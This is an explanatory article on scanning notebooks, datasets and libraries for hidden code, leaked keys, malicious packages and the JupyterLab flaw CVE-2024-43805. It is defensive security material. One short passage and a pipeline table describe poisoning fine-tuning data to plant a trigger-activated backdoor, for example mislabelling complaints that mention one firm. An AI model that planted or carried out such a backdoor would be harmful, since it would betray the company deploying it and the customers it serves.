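# Security scanning of datasets and Jupyter notebooks for poisoning, hidden code and vulnerable dependencies

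## Notebooks, datasets and libraries, and what a scanner looks for

A security scanner for AI projects is a program that automatically inspects the files that go into an AI system and reports known or suspected security problems. These files include notebooks, in which people write and run code, datasets, on which they train models, and open-source libraries, which supply code that others have written. The practice comes from ordinary software engineering, where companies have long checked their code and its libraries for flaws. Machine learning complicates it because training data shapes how the finished product behaves, so a dataset can do damage even if it contains no code.

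An AI pipeline is the chain of steps from gathering data, through training code and libraries, to a deployed model. Suppose a company wants a model that sorts customer complaints by urgency. An engineer copies a notebook, `complaints.ipynb`, from a public tutorial and opens it on a machine that already has PyTorch, the library that does the numerical work of training. The first cell installs two more libraries, Transformers and Datasets, without specifying versions. The second downloads 40,000 labelled complaints from the Hugging Face Hub, a public site where people share models and datasets. The third loads a general language model from the same site and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on the complaints. The company then puts the model into service, although nobody there wrote the notebook, the data, the libraries or the original model.

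### What a notebook file holds

A notebook appears in the browser as a document with runnable code in it. NVIDIA's *Evaluating the Security of Jupyter Environments* describes how the browser sends that code to a Jupyter server, which passes it to a kernel, the process that executes it. The server may run on the engineer's laptop or in the cloud.

On disk, the notebook is a JSON file, a text format made of nested names and values. Jupyter's *The Notebook file format* defines four entries at the top level: two version numbers, the metadata and the list of cells. Cut down to its second cell, the complaints notebook would look like this:

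```json
{
  "nbformat": 4,
  "nbformat_minor": 5,
  "metadata": { "language_info": { "name": "python" } },
  "cells": [
    {
      "cell_type": "code",
      "id": "load-data",
      "execution_count": 2,
      "metadata": { "jupyter": { "source_hidden": false } },
      "source": [
        "from datasets import load_dataset\n",
        "data = load_dataset(\"example-org/complaints\")\n",
        "len(data[\"train\"])"
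      ],
      "outputs": [
        {
          "output_type": "execute_result",
          "execution_count": 2,
          "metadata": {},
          "data": { "text/plain": "40000" }
        }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The code is stored under `source`, either as one string or as a list of strings to be joined. The result of the last run is stored under `outputs`. Here it is a number, but an output can also hold an image, structured data or the full trace of an error. The browser displays saved outputs when the engineer opens the file, before any cell runs. Metadata can hold almost anything. One official field, `source_hidden`, hides a cell's code on screen, so a person reviewing the notebook there can miss code that is still visible in the JSON.

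### What a dataset repository holds

A dataset on the Hub is a repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes. It contains data files in common formats such as CSV or JSON, and a `README.md` file, the dataset card, which documents them. The card can open with a block of settings in YAML, a plain-text notation:

```yaml
configs:
- config_name: default
  data_files:
  - split: train
    path: "data/*.csv"
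  sep: ";"
```

These lines assign every CSV file in one folder to the training portion and set the character that separates the columns. Hugging Face's *Structure your repository* presents such parameters as a way to control loading without custom code. They also give whoever writes the card some say over how the loader runs on other people's machines. (A dataset loader is the code that reads the files and configuration and hands the records to a program.)

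When the notebook calls `load_dataset`, the library downloads the files, picks a loader by their extension, unpacks any archives and saves the data as a table on disk. According to Hugging Face's *Build and load*, the function then checks the number of portions, the number of records in each and the list of files. It can also check each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, but this check is off by default. Somebody with access to the repository could therefore rewrite a thousand complaints, keep the count at 40,000 and pass the default checks. Users can guard against silent changes by naming an exact revision of the repository. Hugging Face asks them to do this in *datasets 5.2.0* (2026), though its stated reason is to make results reproducible.

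Until July 2025, a repository could also include its own loading script, a Python file that Hugging Face allowed to fetch data from any website. Users had to pass `trust_remote_code=True` to run one. In version 4.0.0 of Datasets, Hugging Face removed both support for loading scripts and the setting. Some old scripts remain on the Hub, and the newer library stops with an error when it finds one, as a user reports in the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003*. A notebook that pins an older version of Datasets can still run them.

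Transformers still has the setting, for models. According to Hugging Face's *Customizing models*, a model with an unusual design carries its own Python files in its repository. With `trust_remote_code=True`, Transformers downloads those files and runs them without inspecting the code. They can then reach whatever the engineer's account can, including files, passwords and the company network. Hugging Face's *Loading models* also recommends naming a specific revision, so that the code cannot change after the user has looked at it. Other hubs have the same arrangement, and *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (2026) covers five of them.

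Model weights, the numbers that training produces, are another way for malicious code to get in. Loading them means deserializing a stored file, or turning it back into program objects, which can run code in some formats, such as Python's pickle. The Transformers library loads a safer format, safetensors, by default when the repository offers it.

### How one install line brings in many libraries

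The notebook's first cell reads `%pip install transformers datasets`. Python's standard installer, pip, fetches packages from PyPI, the public Python Package Index. Since the line gives no versions, pip starts with the most recent release of each package. It then does the same for the packages those releases require, and for their requirements in turn. pip's *Dependency Resolution* explains that when two choices are incompatible, pip goes back and tries other versions.

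Hugging Face's *transformers 5.9.0* (2026) lists nine required packages, and Hugging Face lists twelve for Datasets 5.2.0, released in November 2026. Five packages appear in both lists, so installing the two libraries brings in sixteen others, plus anything those sixteen require. One of the five is `huggingface-hub`, which an engineer who typed only the names of the two libraries may not know is installed. Transformers 5.9.0 requires `huggingface-hub` 1.5.0 or later but below 2.0, and Datasets 5.2.0 requires 1.31.0 or later but below 3.0, so pip has to choose a version that is at least 1.31.0 and below 2.0.

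Transformers and Datasets are the notebook's direct dependencies, and the packages they need, directly or indirectly, are its transitive dependencies. A dependency graph shows both kinds, with a node for each package at a specific version and an arrow from each package to every package it needs. An investigator can follow the arrows backwards from a flawed library to the projects that use it.

pip's *Secure installs* warns that, by default, pip does not check for remote tampering and installation can run arbitrary code from the packages. pip's *More on Dependency Resolution* notes that some packages come only as source code, and pip has to build these to find out what they depend on. A malicious package can therefore run code before pip selects it for installation.

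Pinning limits the exposure. In pip's strict sense, it means requiring one exact version with `==`, and `pip freeze` writes such a line for every installed package, including transitive ones. A stricter mode also requires a hash for every file and rejects any file that does not match. The hashes must come from the user's own list. pip uses the hashes PyPI supplies only to detect damaged downloads, because someone who could alter a file at its source might also alter the hash beside it. A local hash proves only that the file is the same one recorded earlier, so pip will still install a file that was already harmful when its hash was recorded.

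### Three kinds of harm

Hidden code is code inside a notebook, data file or configuration that runs without the user intending it to. The damage happens on the machine that opens or loads the file, and it usually has nothing to do with the model. For example, an attacker may only want the engineer's passwords.

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker wants, such as marking every complaint that mentions a certain firm as trivial. The behaviour may be a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Each poisoned record can be an ordinary sentence with an ordinary label, so a search for suspicious code would find nothing.

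A library can be vulnerable, meaning it has an accidental flaw that an attacker might exploit, or malicious, meaning someone built that release to do harm. Attackers may publish malicious releases under a name that resembles a popular package's or through a maintainer's stolen account.

### Why a flaw and a planted release need different checks

For both, scanners rely on advisories, which are public records of flaws or malicious releases. A sample record in OSV's *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source* concerns Buildah, a tool for packaging software. The record has its own identifier and a CVE number, the industry's label for a known flaw, and lists every version before 1.25.0 as affected. A scanner therefore reports Buildah 1.24.0 but not 1.25.0. Malicious packages have records in the same format, with identifiers that begin "MAL-". In an example from *Detecting Malicious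 Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026), one record covers all versions of "reuests", a package whose name is a misspelling of the popular library Requests.

Accidental flaws and malicious releases share a format, but the defender needs to know different things about each. An accidental flaw may be present in years of releases, so the defender needs the exact range of affected versions. Reachability analysis checks whether the company's code can ever call the flawed function, and the flaw is far less urgent if it can't. The remedy is normally to upgrade. Installing a malicious release may be enough to do the damage, so a defender who finds one afterwards has to work out what it stole. An upgrade may also have brought it in, because pip picks the newest version when a requirement is unpinned.

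GitHub's human curators verify the package, version range and severity before a reviewed advisory on a vulnerability goes out. Malware advisories go out without anyone reading each one first, because "hours matter more than nuance", as Ankit Kumar Honey, who leads the team responsible for GitHub's dependency alerts, writes in *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*. Publishing this quickly lets some mistakes through, and the shared collection from which GitHub imports the malware reports has a folder of withdrawn ones. GitHub's importer also publishes nothing if a batch exceeds a set size, in case someone has corrupted the feed.

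The two dangers also call for different timing, because upgrading promptly closes known flaws but waiting a few days gives others time to expose a planted release. Douglas recommends waiting at least three days. He says most malicious packages have a record by then, but gives no figures. Waiting seems the better default for routine updates but a poor one for urgent security fixes.

### What scanners have in common

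Nearly every scanner begins with an inventory. For libraries, this is a full list of installed versions, taken from a file of pinned versions or from a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what a system contains. The complaints notebook has neither. A scanner that reads only its first cell finds two library names and no versions, so it has to inspect the machine on which the notebook ran or resolve the dependencies itself, which may produce different versions from those pip installed that day.

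Next, the scanner parses the code. Bandit, a scanner for Python, turns each file into a syntax tree, a structured form of the program, and runs its rules over the parts of the tree. This is called static analysis because the scanner examines the code without running it. For a notebook, the scanner must first extract the code from the JSON and deal with lines such as `%pip install`, which are not Python.

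The scanner then compares what it has parsed with rules, advisories or signatures of known malware. Hugging Face scans the Hub in three such ways, for known malware, dangerous code in pickle files, and passwords and keys. None of these scans checks whether the labels on the complaints have been falsified.

A scanner finishes by ranking and reporting its findings. According to Real Python's *Bandit*, Bandit grades each finding by severity (how bad the problem would be) and confidence (how likely it is to be real). A useful report also gives the location of each problem. For each finding, jupysec, a tool NVIDIA built to audit Jupyter installations, lists the file, the offending line, the reason it is risky and a suggested fix. One of its rules flags scripts that run whenever JupyterLab, the usual notebook interface, starts. Such a script may connect the user to a data store or send data to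 an attacker, and jupysec cannot distinguish between the two.

### How to measure a scanner's mistakes

A false positive is a harmless item that the scanner flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. Suppose a company scans 1,000 notebooks, 20 of which contain hidden code, and the scanner flags 50. Of those 50, 15 are harmful and 35 are false positives. The 5 harmful notebooks it didn't flag are false negatives.

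Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 15/50, or 30%. Recall is the share of harmful notebooks that the scanner catches, here 15/20, or 75%. Stricter rules might cut the alarms to 12, with 10 of them right, which would raise precision to 83% but lower recall to 50%. Accuracy is a poor guide when harmful notebooks are rare. The original scanner classifies 960 of the 1,000 notebooks correctly, but a scanner that never raised an alarm would classify 980 correctly.

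Precision is easier to measure than recall, because people can examine the 50 alarms. Measuring recall requires knowing how many harmful notebooks there were in total, which nobody knows outside a prepared test.

### Where each harm enters the complaints pipeline

| Step | What can enter or go wrong | What a check has to read |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer opens the notebook | Hidden code in saved outputs or metadata | The whole JSON file, beyond the code cells |
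| The first cell installs libraries | A malicious release, which may act at once, or a vulnerable one, which lies dormant | The exact versions of all packages, transitive ones included |
| The second cell loads the dataset | Hidden code in an old loading script, or settings that misuse the loader | The repository's scripts and YAML |
| The third cell loads the base model | Hidden code in the model's Python files or in a pickle file | Those files, at the revision in use |
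| The third cell fine-tunes the model | Poisoned complaints | The records themselves and where they came from |
| The company deploys the model | Strangers' input reaches a vulnerable library, or a trigger sets off a backdoor | The deployed versions and the model's behaviour |

Hidden code and malicious releases can cause harm on the engineer's machine within seconds, but poisoned complaints may have no noticeable effect until the model is in service, perhaps months later. By then the company may no longer have the copy of the dataset it used for training.

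## Scanning notebooks for secrets, unsafe calls and vulnerable imports: the Kaggle study and NB Defense

Many of the problems that scanners find in notebooks are their authors' mistakes, such as a password left in a cell or a file loaded in an unsafe way. NVIDIA's *Analyzing the Security of Machine Learning Research Code*, from the second half of 2023, counts such mistakes in code from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions.

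### What NVIDIA found on Kaggle

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the security of AI systems, took the Python files and notebooks from about 140 GB of users' public code that Kaggle had recently released. These roughly 3.5 million files had run on Kaggle between April 2020 and August 2023. Many are revisions of others because Kaggle lets users save versions of their work.

The team searched for credentials with TruffleHog, which looks for passwords and keys in known formats and tries each one on the service it belongs to. The team found more than 140 distinct keys that still worked, for services including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and GitHub, and reported them to Kaggle on August 24, 2023. That is roughly one working key for every 25,000 files. Users probably exposed more keys than this, because TruffleHog can confirm a key only if it has a test for that service, and the count leaves out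 keys that their owners had already cancelled.

The team searched for unsafe code with Semgrep, a static-analysis tool that compares code with patterns called rules. Semgrep could not read notebooks, so the team converted them to ordinary Python files and then applied 162 rules. Some came from Semgrep's standard Python set, and the security firm Trail of Bits wrote the others for machine-learning code.

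The most common finding was unsafe deserialization, mainly of pickle files, which can run code when loaded. Pickle was among the 50 most imported modules, with almost 5,000 imports, while ONNX, a safer format for models, had nine. NVIDIA also found over 45,000 places where code loaded pickle files through the common data libraries pandas, joblib or NumPy, so searching only for `import pickle` could miss most of the loading. One user's code loaded every file in a folder with pickle allowed, so a single malicious file in that folder could have run an attacker's code.

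Other findings were less alarming. Most XML warnings came from a pandas function that reads tables from web pages, and most warnings about mishandled sensitive information came from addresses that began with `http` instead of `https`. Some users misspelled library names, writing `panda` for `pandas` or `mathplotlib` for `matplotlib`. This usually causes only an error, but in an install command it could install a malicious package with the misspelled name. The team also found no imports of four well-known tools for testing models against manipulated inputs.

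These counts measure risky habits, not attacks. The team found nobody loading pickled files from a source that an outsider could easily hijack, and Google's Safe Browsing service linked none of the web addresses in the code to malware. NVIDIA expects only some of the findings to be exploitable. It also warns that deserialization may rank so high partly because more of the rules cover it.

NVIDIA attributes these habits to researchers putting quick experiments first and not thinking of themselves as targets, since they usually run no public service. Kaggle may make this worse, because its competitions reward speed and accuracy and its machines are separate from the researchers' own. This is a theory, since the team studied code and did not interview anyone. In *Announcing NB Defense*, King (2022), who worked at Amazon Web Services before joining the security firm Protect AI, offers some support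 from personal experience, describing the temptation to write an access token into a notebook in the rush to get something working. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) cites Ramsingh and Verma, who instead blame poor awareness of threats and too little technical expertise. Training helps people who do not know the risk, but people in a hurry need a check that runs automatically.

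### Newer counts of leaked keys

In 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz spent a month scanning thousands of public code repositories and found hundreds of working secrets. According to Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, notebooks held more of them than any other type of file. Half of the ten most common kinds of secret were related to AI, although Wiz had not set out to look at AI projects. Wiz estimates that about 40% of the secrets could have a real impact on companies, and 56% of those were in employees' personal repositories, which a company is less likely to scan. Wiz says the study was not systematic, and it has not published how it chose its targets, so these figures may not hold for GitHub as a whole.

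Notebooks leak so much partly because they save their outputs. In one of Wiz's examples, a developer followed the usual advice and loaded a key from the computer's settings instead of writing it in the code. The developer then printed the settings to check them, and Jupyter saved the key in the notebook. Even without a print command, Jupyter displays the value of a variable typed on the last line of a cell. Error messages can also expose the layout of a developer's files and network.

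A second Wiz study, the *Exposure Report* of November 2025, covered the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. Excluding the few companies with no presence on GitHub, 65% had at least one verified leak. The researchers searched deleted copies of repositories and employees' own accounts as well as the companies' main pages. At LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, they found keys in several types of file, including notebooks, and some of these keys gave access to the whole organisation's account. A Hugging Face token from another company gave access to about 1,000 private models.

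The broadest recent figure, from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), is 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) during 2025, 34% more than the year before. Public commits grew by 43%, so each contained slightly fewer secrets on average. The total covers every type of file, and it cannot be compared with NVIDIA's 140 because NVIDIA counted only keys that still worked.

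In *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem*, Jiang, Pressato and colleagues (2025) report finding no security issues in notebook documents. This is weak evidence that notebooks are free of keys or pickle loads, because they describe no scan for either. They collected 8,647 notebooks from GitHub and 1,038 from Kaggle, but they were mostly looking for ordinary bugs, and examined 230 of them by hand. For the security part of the study, they looked for fixes in the history of the software that runs notebooks.

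### How NB Defense checks a notebook

Protect AI launched NB Defense in December 2022 as a free scanner for notebooks. It comes as a JupyterLab extension and a command-line tool. Both look for secrets, personal data, libraries with known vulnerabilities and licences that a company does not accept.

The scanner first has to separate the notebook's code from its saved outputs. It searches both, so a report can show which cell has a problem and whether the problem is in the code or the output. Protect AI's *Secrets Detection* explains that NB Defense passes this text to detect-secrets, an open-source tool from Yelp. Some of the tool's rules look for the known formats of keys from particular services, such as GitHub, Slack or Stripe. Another looks for words such as "password".

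Two further rules look for strings that appear random, and they measure this with Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\,\log_2 p(c)$$

Here *p(c)* is the share of the string's characters that are the character *c*. A string of identical characters scores 0, and one in which every character is different scores the base-2 logarithm of its length. NB Defense's default limit is 4.5 for strings in Base64, a common encoding that uses 64 characters. Only a string with at least 23 different characters can score that high, so a 20-character password can never trigger this rule. The scanner will miss it unless it recognizes the password's format or a nearby word. The limit for hexadecimal strings, which use only 16 characters, is 3.0. File hashes and revision numbers usually score above that, so an engineer who names an exact revision of a dataset, as Hugging Face recommends, may get a false alarm.

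NB Defense checks for personal data, such as customers' names, using a small English language model that runs on the user's own computer. Users of the extension may have to install this model themselves. Protect AI's *JupyterLab Extension* shows the error message that the personal-data check gives if the model is missing.

NB Defense finds vulnerable libraries with Trivy, a scanner from Aqua Security that compares installed versions with advisories. According to Protect AI's *CVE Detection*, the extension lists the modules that the notebook imports, finds the packages they belong to and looks up the versions installed in the notebook's kernel. The command-line tool reads `requirements.txt`, the file where a project lists its libraries, and checks only lines that give an exact version, so it would check `numpy==1.0.0` but skip `numpy>=1.0.0`. Neither tool gets its list of libraries from install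 commands in the notebook.

The licence check gets its packages the same way and compares each licence with a list of accepted ones. King's example is a package under the GNU General Public License, which could oblige a company to disclose its own code. Protect AI's *License Detection* shows that the command-line tool also reports a package if it finds no licence or the line gives no exact version. An unpinned library can therefore appear in the report as a licence problem even though the vulnerability check skipped it.

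At launch, the extension checked only for secrets and personal data, and users needed the command-line tool for the other two checks. Protect AI later added both to the extension, so the remaining differences concern what each version reads and when it can run:

| | JupyterLab extension | Command-line tool |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets and personal data | In the open notebook | In every notebook in a folder or repository |
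| Vulnerabilities and licences | Packages the notebook imports, at their installed versions | Exactly pinned lines in `requirements.txt` |
| Automatic scans before a commit or during a build | No | Yes |

NB Defense suits a notebook's author better than someone who has just downloaded the notebook. It doesn't run code itself, and Protect AI tells users to run every cell before scanning so that there are outputs to search. The extension's dependency checks also work only if the packages are already installed. Following these instructions with a downloaded notebook would run any hidden code or malicious package before the scan began.

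NB Defense appears to be nearly dormant. Protect AI made it open source in October 2023, and Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, later bought the firm. Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced in October 2025 that it had finished building Protect AI's technology into Prisma AIRS, its commercial platform. In August 2026 the newest release of NB Defense on PyPI was still version 1.0.5. People can still install the command-line tool, but the extension works only with JupyterLab 3 and cannot run in the current Jupyter Notebook 7.6, which uses JupyterLab 4.6, according to Jupyter's *Changelog*.

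### How general code checkers read notebooks

Most code checkers look for files that end in `.py` and skip notebooks. In *Enhance SAST to scan Jupyter notebook files*, a request to the code-hosting service GitLab, a user complained that its security scanner never ran on their notebooks. A team in that position may take the lack of warnings as a sign that its code is safe, when the scanner has read none of it.

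The usual solution is to convert the notebook with nbconvert, Jupyter's own conversion tool, as NVIDIA did. It turns text cells into comments and leaves out the saved outputs. It also rewrites notebook-only commands as function calls. A line that starts with an exclamation mark goes to the operating system, and a line that starts with a percent sign is a "magic", a shortcut built into Jupyter:

```python
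# In the notebook
!pip install pandas scikit-learn

# After conversion
get_ipython().system('pip install pandas scikit-learn')
```

A checker can now parse the whole file, but the install command has become a string inside a function call. The checker would need a specific rule to report that the command doesn't specify versions.

Selvi (2023), in *Using Semgrep with Jupyter Notebook files*, describes how to scan notebooks without converting them first. Selvi, of the security consultancy NCC Group, noticed while reviewing clients' code that Semgrep ignored notebooks. Semgrep had an experimental "extract mode" for code stored inside other kinds of file, but it could not join the list of strings in which a notebook stores each cell. Selvi wrote that feature, and Semgrep included it in version 1.5.1 in January 2023. In Selvi's test, Semgrep found a use of pickle and gave its line number in the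 notebook file itself, which is easier to locate than a line in a converted copy. However, Selvi's rule extracts the `source` of every cell, including text cells, and does not translate notebook-only commands. Semgrep has since listed extract mode as a deprecated experiment, so conversion is the safer choice for a new project.

Once a checker can read the code, what it finds depends on its rules. Trail of Bits' *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* describes eleven rules for machine-learning libraries. Five of them look for functions that could run an attacker's code, mostly because the functions use pickle internally. PyTorch, for example, has functions that share objects between the machines in a training job, and a programmer may not realise that they pickle those objects first. Another rule covers NumPy's `load` function, which accepted pickle files by default until the developers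 changed this after a vulnerability report in 2019. The rule flags any call that sets `allow_pickle` to `True` or to a positive number, which has the same effect, but it misses calls that take the setting from a variable. Five of the other rules concern bugs or slow code, such as random numbers that repeat when several processes load data at once, so counting every finding would overstate the security risk.

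Bandit, the Python scanner from the previous section, also needs a converted file. Ruff, a newer checker that includes versions of many Bandit rules, can read notebooks directly. Ruff's *Experimental release for Jupyter notebook integration* introduced this as an opt-in feature.

### How dangerous is code copied from Stack Overflow?

Notebook authors often copy code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *On Code Reuse from StackOverflow*, used Bandit to check whether this copying introduces security problems. They collected 3.76 million pieces of notebook code from 188,302 GitHub repositories created between 2013 and April 2020, and compared them with 4.2 million pieces from Stack Overflow. They counted two pieces as a match if they were identical apart from spacing and comments, or if a comparison tool rated them at least 80%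 similar. They kept only the matches where the code had appeared on Stack Overflow first, which left 193,248 pieces of notebook code.

Bandit reported 7,039 security problems in them, about one for every 27 pieces. The ten most common types account for 6,425 of these problems, and Bandit grades 5,171 of those as low severity and 1,254 as medium. Only 66 findings in the whole study were high severity. Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful reuse is not a severe problem in notebooks.

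However, Bandit's grades are only a rough guide to danger. The most common finding, with 1,705 cases, was Python's `assert` statement, which checks that something is true and is harmless in most notebooks. The second most common was importing pickle, with 1,464 cases. Bandit grades both as low. It gives the pickle import the same grade whether the notebook loads a file its author made, which is safe, or one from a stranger, which can give the stranger control of the computer.

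Bandit may also have missed many problems. It cannot analyse code it cannot parse, and another tool in the study reported 50,297 syntax errors. If each came from a different piece of code, about a quarter of the sample was not valid Python. Some of the most copied pieces were in Python 2, an old version of the language, or contained notebook magics. The researchers also left out Stack Overflow code of five lines or fewer, although loading a pickle file takes only one or two. They didn't scan notebook code from other sources, so the study cannot show whether copied code is more or less safe than what authors write themselves. It does suggest that glaring flaws are uncommon in the longer pieces that people copy.

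### A six-cell example

Suppose the engineer from the previous section writes a second notebook to compare two models that sort complaints. The bracketed numbers are the execution counts Jupyter saves with each cell, and the lines marked "saved output" show results from the last run.

```text
[1]  !pip install pandas scikit-learn

[2]  import os, pickle
     import pandas as pd
     path = "our_model.pkl"

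[7]  key = os.environ["LABEL_SERVICE_KEY"]
     key
         saved output: (a random 40-character key)

[6]  with open(path, "rb") as f:
         model = pickle.load(f)

[4]  data = pd.read_csv("complaints.csv")
     data.head(1)
         saved output: Maria Lindqvist, "Still no refund"

[5]  path = "downloads/better_model.pkl"
```

The third cell loads the key correctly and then displays it. Semgrep and Bandit miss this because the converted file has no outputs. NB Defense searches the output, and a random 40-character key in Base64 scores about 4.8, above the limit of 4.5. TruffleHog can also read the notebook file, but with NVIDIA's settings it reports the key only if it has a test for this labelling service. If the notebook is already on GitHub, the engineer has to cancel the key and get a new one, because the repository's history still contains the old key even after the output is deleted.

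NB Defense's language model should recognise the customer's name in the fifth cell. The other tools do not look for personal data.

None of NB Defense's checks reports that the first cell installs libraries without pinning their versions. The extension looks up the installed version of pandas because the notebook imports it, but misses scikit-learn, which the notebook never imports by name. Python loads scikit-learn only when it opens the pickled model. The command-line tool has no `requirements.txt` to read. If the engineer adds one that lists the two libraries without versions, the vulnerability check skips both and the licence check reports them as unpinned. A file made with `pip freeze` would let both checks work.

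In the converted file, Bandit flags the pickle import and the call that loads the model, and Semgrep's standard rules also warn against pickle. Trail of Bits' machine-learning rules add nothing here because they cover libraries that use pickle internally. None of these warnings identifies the file that the notebook loaded.

The execution counts show that the notebook opened the downloaded model, although anyone who reads the cells from top to bottom would conclude that it opened `our_model.pkl`. The engineer ran the last cell fifth and the loading cell sixth, so any code hidden in the downloaded file has already run. A colleague who runs the cells in order will load the company's own model and notice nothing wrong. No cell has the number 3, so the engineer either deleted that cell or ran it again later. A deleted cell may have changed anything in the kernel's memory. Jiang and colleagues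 describe an innocent case in which programmers renamed a function but forgot to update some of the code that used it. The notebook kept working because the old function was still in memory.

Static analysis has a similar difficulty with code that a notebook puts together while it runs. If a cell downloads text and passes it to `exec`, Python's function for running text as code, Bandit can flag the call but cannot examine the text, which is not in the file and may change later. Checking the text would require running the notebook on an isolated machine and recording what it does.

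### Experiments or production code

Some of these findings would matter little if notebooks were just isolated experiments. Kaggle runs users' code on temporary machines separate from their own computers, so a malicious pickle file there would have little to steal or damage. Most projects in the Stack Overflow study were also small and personal.

NVIDIA doubts that the separation holds, because people reuse code and keep the habits they form during research. In a similar analysis of more than 300 highly ranked machine-learning repositories on GitHub, NVIDIA found the same range of problems, including credentials in the code. Companies also run notebooks in less isolated places than Kaggle. Jiang and colleagues note that many put notebook servers on corporate networks or shared platforms, and cite a 2022 ransomware attack that encrypted users' notebooks.

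Isolation is a weak defense against leaked keys because a key works from any computer, even if the author used it only on an isolated machine. One token that Wiz found gave access to 1,000 private models. Isolation is more useful against unsafe calls, which do harm only where someone runs them on a malicious file. It is unclear how often such code moves from a notebook into a product, and none of these studies covers that step. A company can still treat the two problems differently by blocking any commit that contains a key, while allowing pickle in experiments and checking for it again when code leaves the notebook.

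## Notebooks that attack when opened: the JupyterLab flaw CVE-2024-43805

An unsafe call in a code cell does nothing until someone runs the cell, but a crafted notebook can attack as soon as someone opens it if the program that displays it has a flaw. JupyterLab had such a flaw, CVE-2024-43805, which its developers disclosed in August 2024.

### How a script on the page reaches the kernel

An open notebook involves a page in the browser, the Jupyter server and the kernel. Jupyter's *Architecture* describes the server as a hub, because the page, the file on disk and the kernel cannot communicate directly. When the engineer opens `complaints.ipynb`, the server reads the file and sends it to the browser, which turns it into a page. The browser sends code through the server to the kernel, which receives the same request whether a person pressed the run button or a script on the page sent it.

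By default, the server creates a random token when it starts, and the browser has to present this token once to log in. After that, a cookie keeps the engineer logged in. The browser sends the cookie with requests from any script on the Jupyter page, including scripts that came from the notebook.

The server can also give each user separate permissions to read, write and execute, but Jupyter leaves these limits off by default. They would help little here because the engineer needs permission to execute code, which Jupyter's developers consider roughly equal to having all the others.

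An attacker's script on the page can therefore read and delete files, start a kernel and run Python with the engineer's permissions. This kind of attack is cross-site scripting (XSS).

### How Jupyter decides which scripts may run

Jupyter cannot ban HTML and scripts from notebooks, because tables and interactive charts depend on them. Instead, it relies on two defences meant to stop code from running just because a user has opened a notebook that someone else wrote.

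One defense is sanitizing, which strips scripts and other dangerous parts from HTML before the browser displays it. Jupyter always sanitizes text cells, which are written in Markdown, a simple notation that can include HTML. It sanitizes saved outputs only if it does not trust the notebook.

The other defence is the trust mechanism, which works like this:

1. When the engineer runs a notebook and saves it, the server computes a signature from the contents and a secret key. It stores the signature in a database that only the engineer's account can write to.
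2. When the engineer opens a notebook, the server computes its signature again and looks for a match in the database.
3. If it finds one, the saved outputs may run scripts. Otherwise Jupyter cleans the HTML and blocks the scripts.

The database has no signature for a notebook that came from a stranger or that somebody has altered since the engineer saved it. If the engineer reruns only some cells of a stranger's notebook and saves it, the file stays untrusted because it still contains outputs from the cells that the engineer didn't rerun.

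A signature shows that the user produced or accepted a notebook's outputs, but not that they are harmless. Each person has a different key, so a colleague's notebook arrives untrusted and its interactive charts may not work. The recipient can rerun the notebook, which may take hours, or choose "Trust Notebook" from the menu, which signs the file without inspecting it. A team can also share one signature database, but then one member's careless decision to trust a notebook applies to everyone.

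### How a crafted notebook got past the cleaning

CVE-2024-43805 was a gap in how JupyterLab cleaned notebook HTML. It allowed an attack called DOM clobbering, which needs no script in the notebook. The DOM is the browser's internal model of a page, and scripts can look up some of its elements by name. If a notebook contains an element with a name that JupyterLab's own code looks up, that code may find the attacker's element instead. The cleaning removed scripts but allowed such names, so harmless-looking HTML could change how trusted code behaved.

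The trust mechanism did not prevent the attack, because the HTML could be in a text cell, which Jupyter cleans and displays whether or not it trusts the notebook. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2536* (2026), a victim only had to open a malicious notebook or preview a malicious Markdown file. The attacker could then read any data the victim could read and send any request as the victim. MITRE's official record, *HTML injection in Jupyter Notebook and JupyterLab leading to DOM Clobbering* (2024), rates the flaw's severity as high, at 7.6 out of 10.

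| Program | Affected versions | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| JupyterLab 3 and earlier | All before 3.6.8 | 3.6.8 |
| JupyterLab 4 | 4.0.0 to 4.2.4 | 4.2.5 |
| Jupyter Notebook 7 | 7.0.0 to 7.2.1 | 7.2.2 |
| Jupyter Notebook 6 | None | Not needed |

The last row comes from *CVE-2024-43805*, a page in the security tracker of the Linux distribution Debian. According to the page, the vulnerable code first appeared in Notebook 7.0.

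The fix made the cleaning stricter about named elements. Jupyter warned that this could break the display of some Markdown and provided a setting, `allowNamedProperties`, that restores the old behaviour. Jupyter had no workaround for the underlying weakness, but administrators who could not update quickly could reduce the risk by turning off the plugins for mathematical formulas and Markdown previews.

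OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2535* (2026) describes an earlier XSS flaw in Markdown previews, with the same consequences, that Jupyter fixed in JupyterLab 4.0.11. People who upgraded to that version were still exposed to CVE-2024-43805.

### Why a study of thousands of notebooks found no attacks

Jiang and colleagues report that they found no security issues in notebook documents, then immediately cite CVE-2024-43805. These statements are compatible because the flaw was in JupyterLab, and a crafted notebook would only have carried the HTML that exploited it.

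Their sample was also unlikely to include crafted notebooks. The GitHub notebooks came from 376 active projects among the 1,000 with the most stars, and the Kaggle notebooks were among the site's most popular. An attacker would more likely email a notebook to a chosen victim or put it in an obscure repository. When the researchers compared versions of a notebook, they mostly parsed its Python code, which leaves out the text cells and saved outputs where malicious HTML would be. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how many crafted notebooks exist.

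For the security part of the study, the researchers collected 40,962 commits from 156 repositories of three groups that develop Jupyter's infrastructure. They searched the commit messages for security terms, which left 400 commits. A language model matched 323 of those to a standard list of dangerous weaknesses, and manual checks reduced the number to 62.

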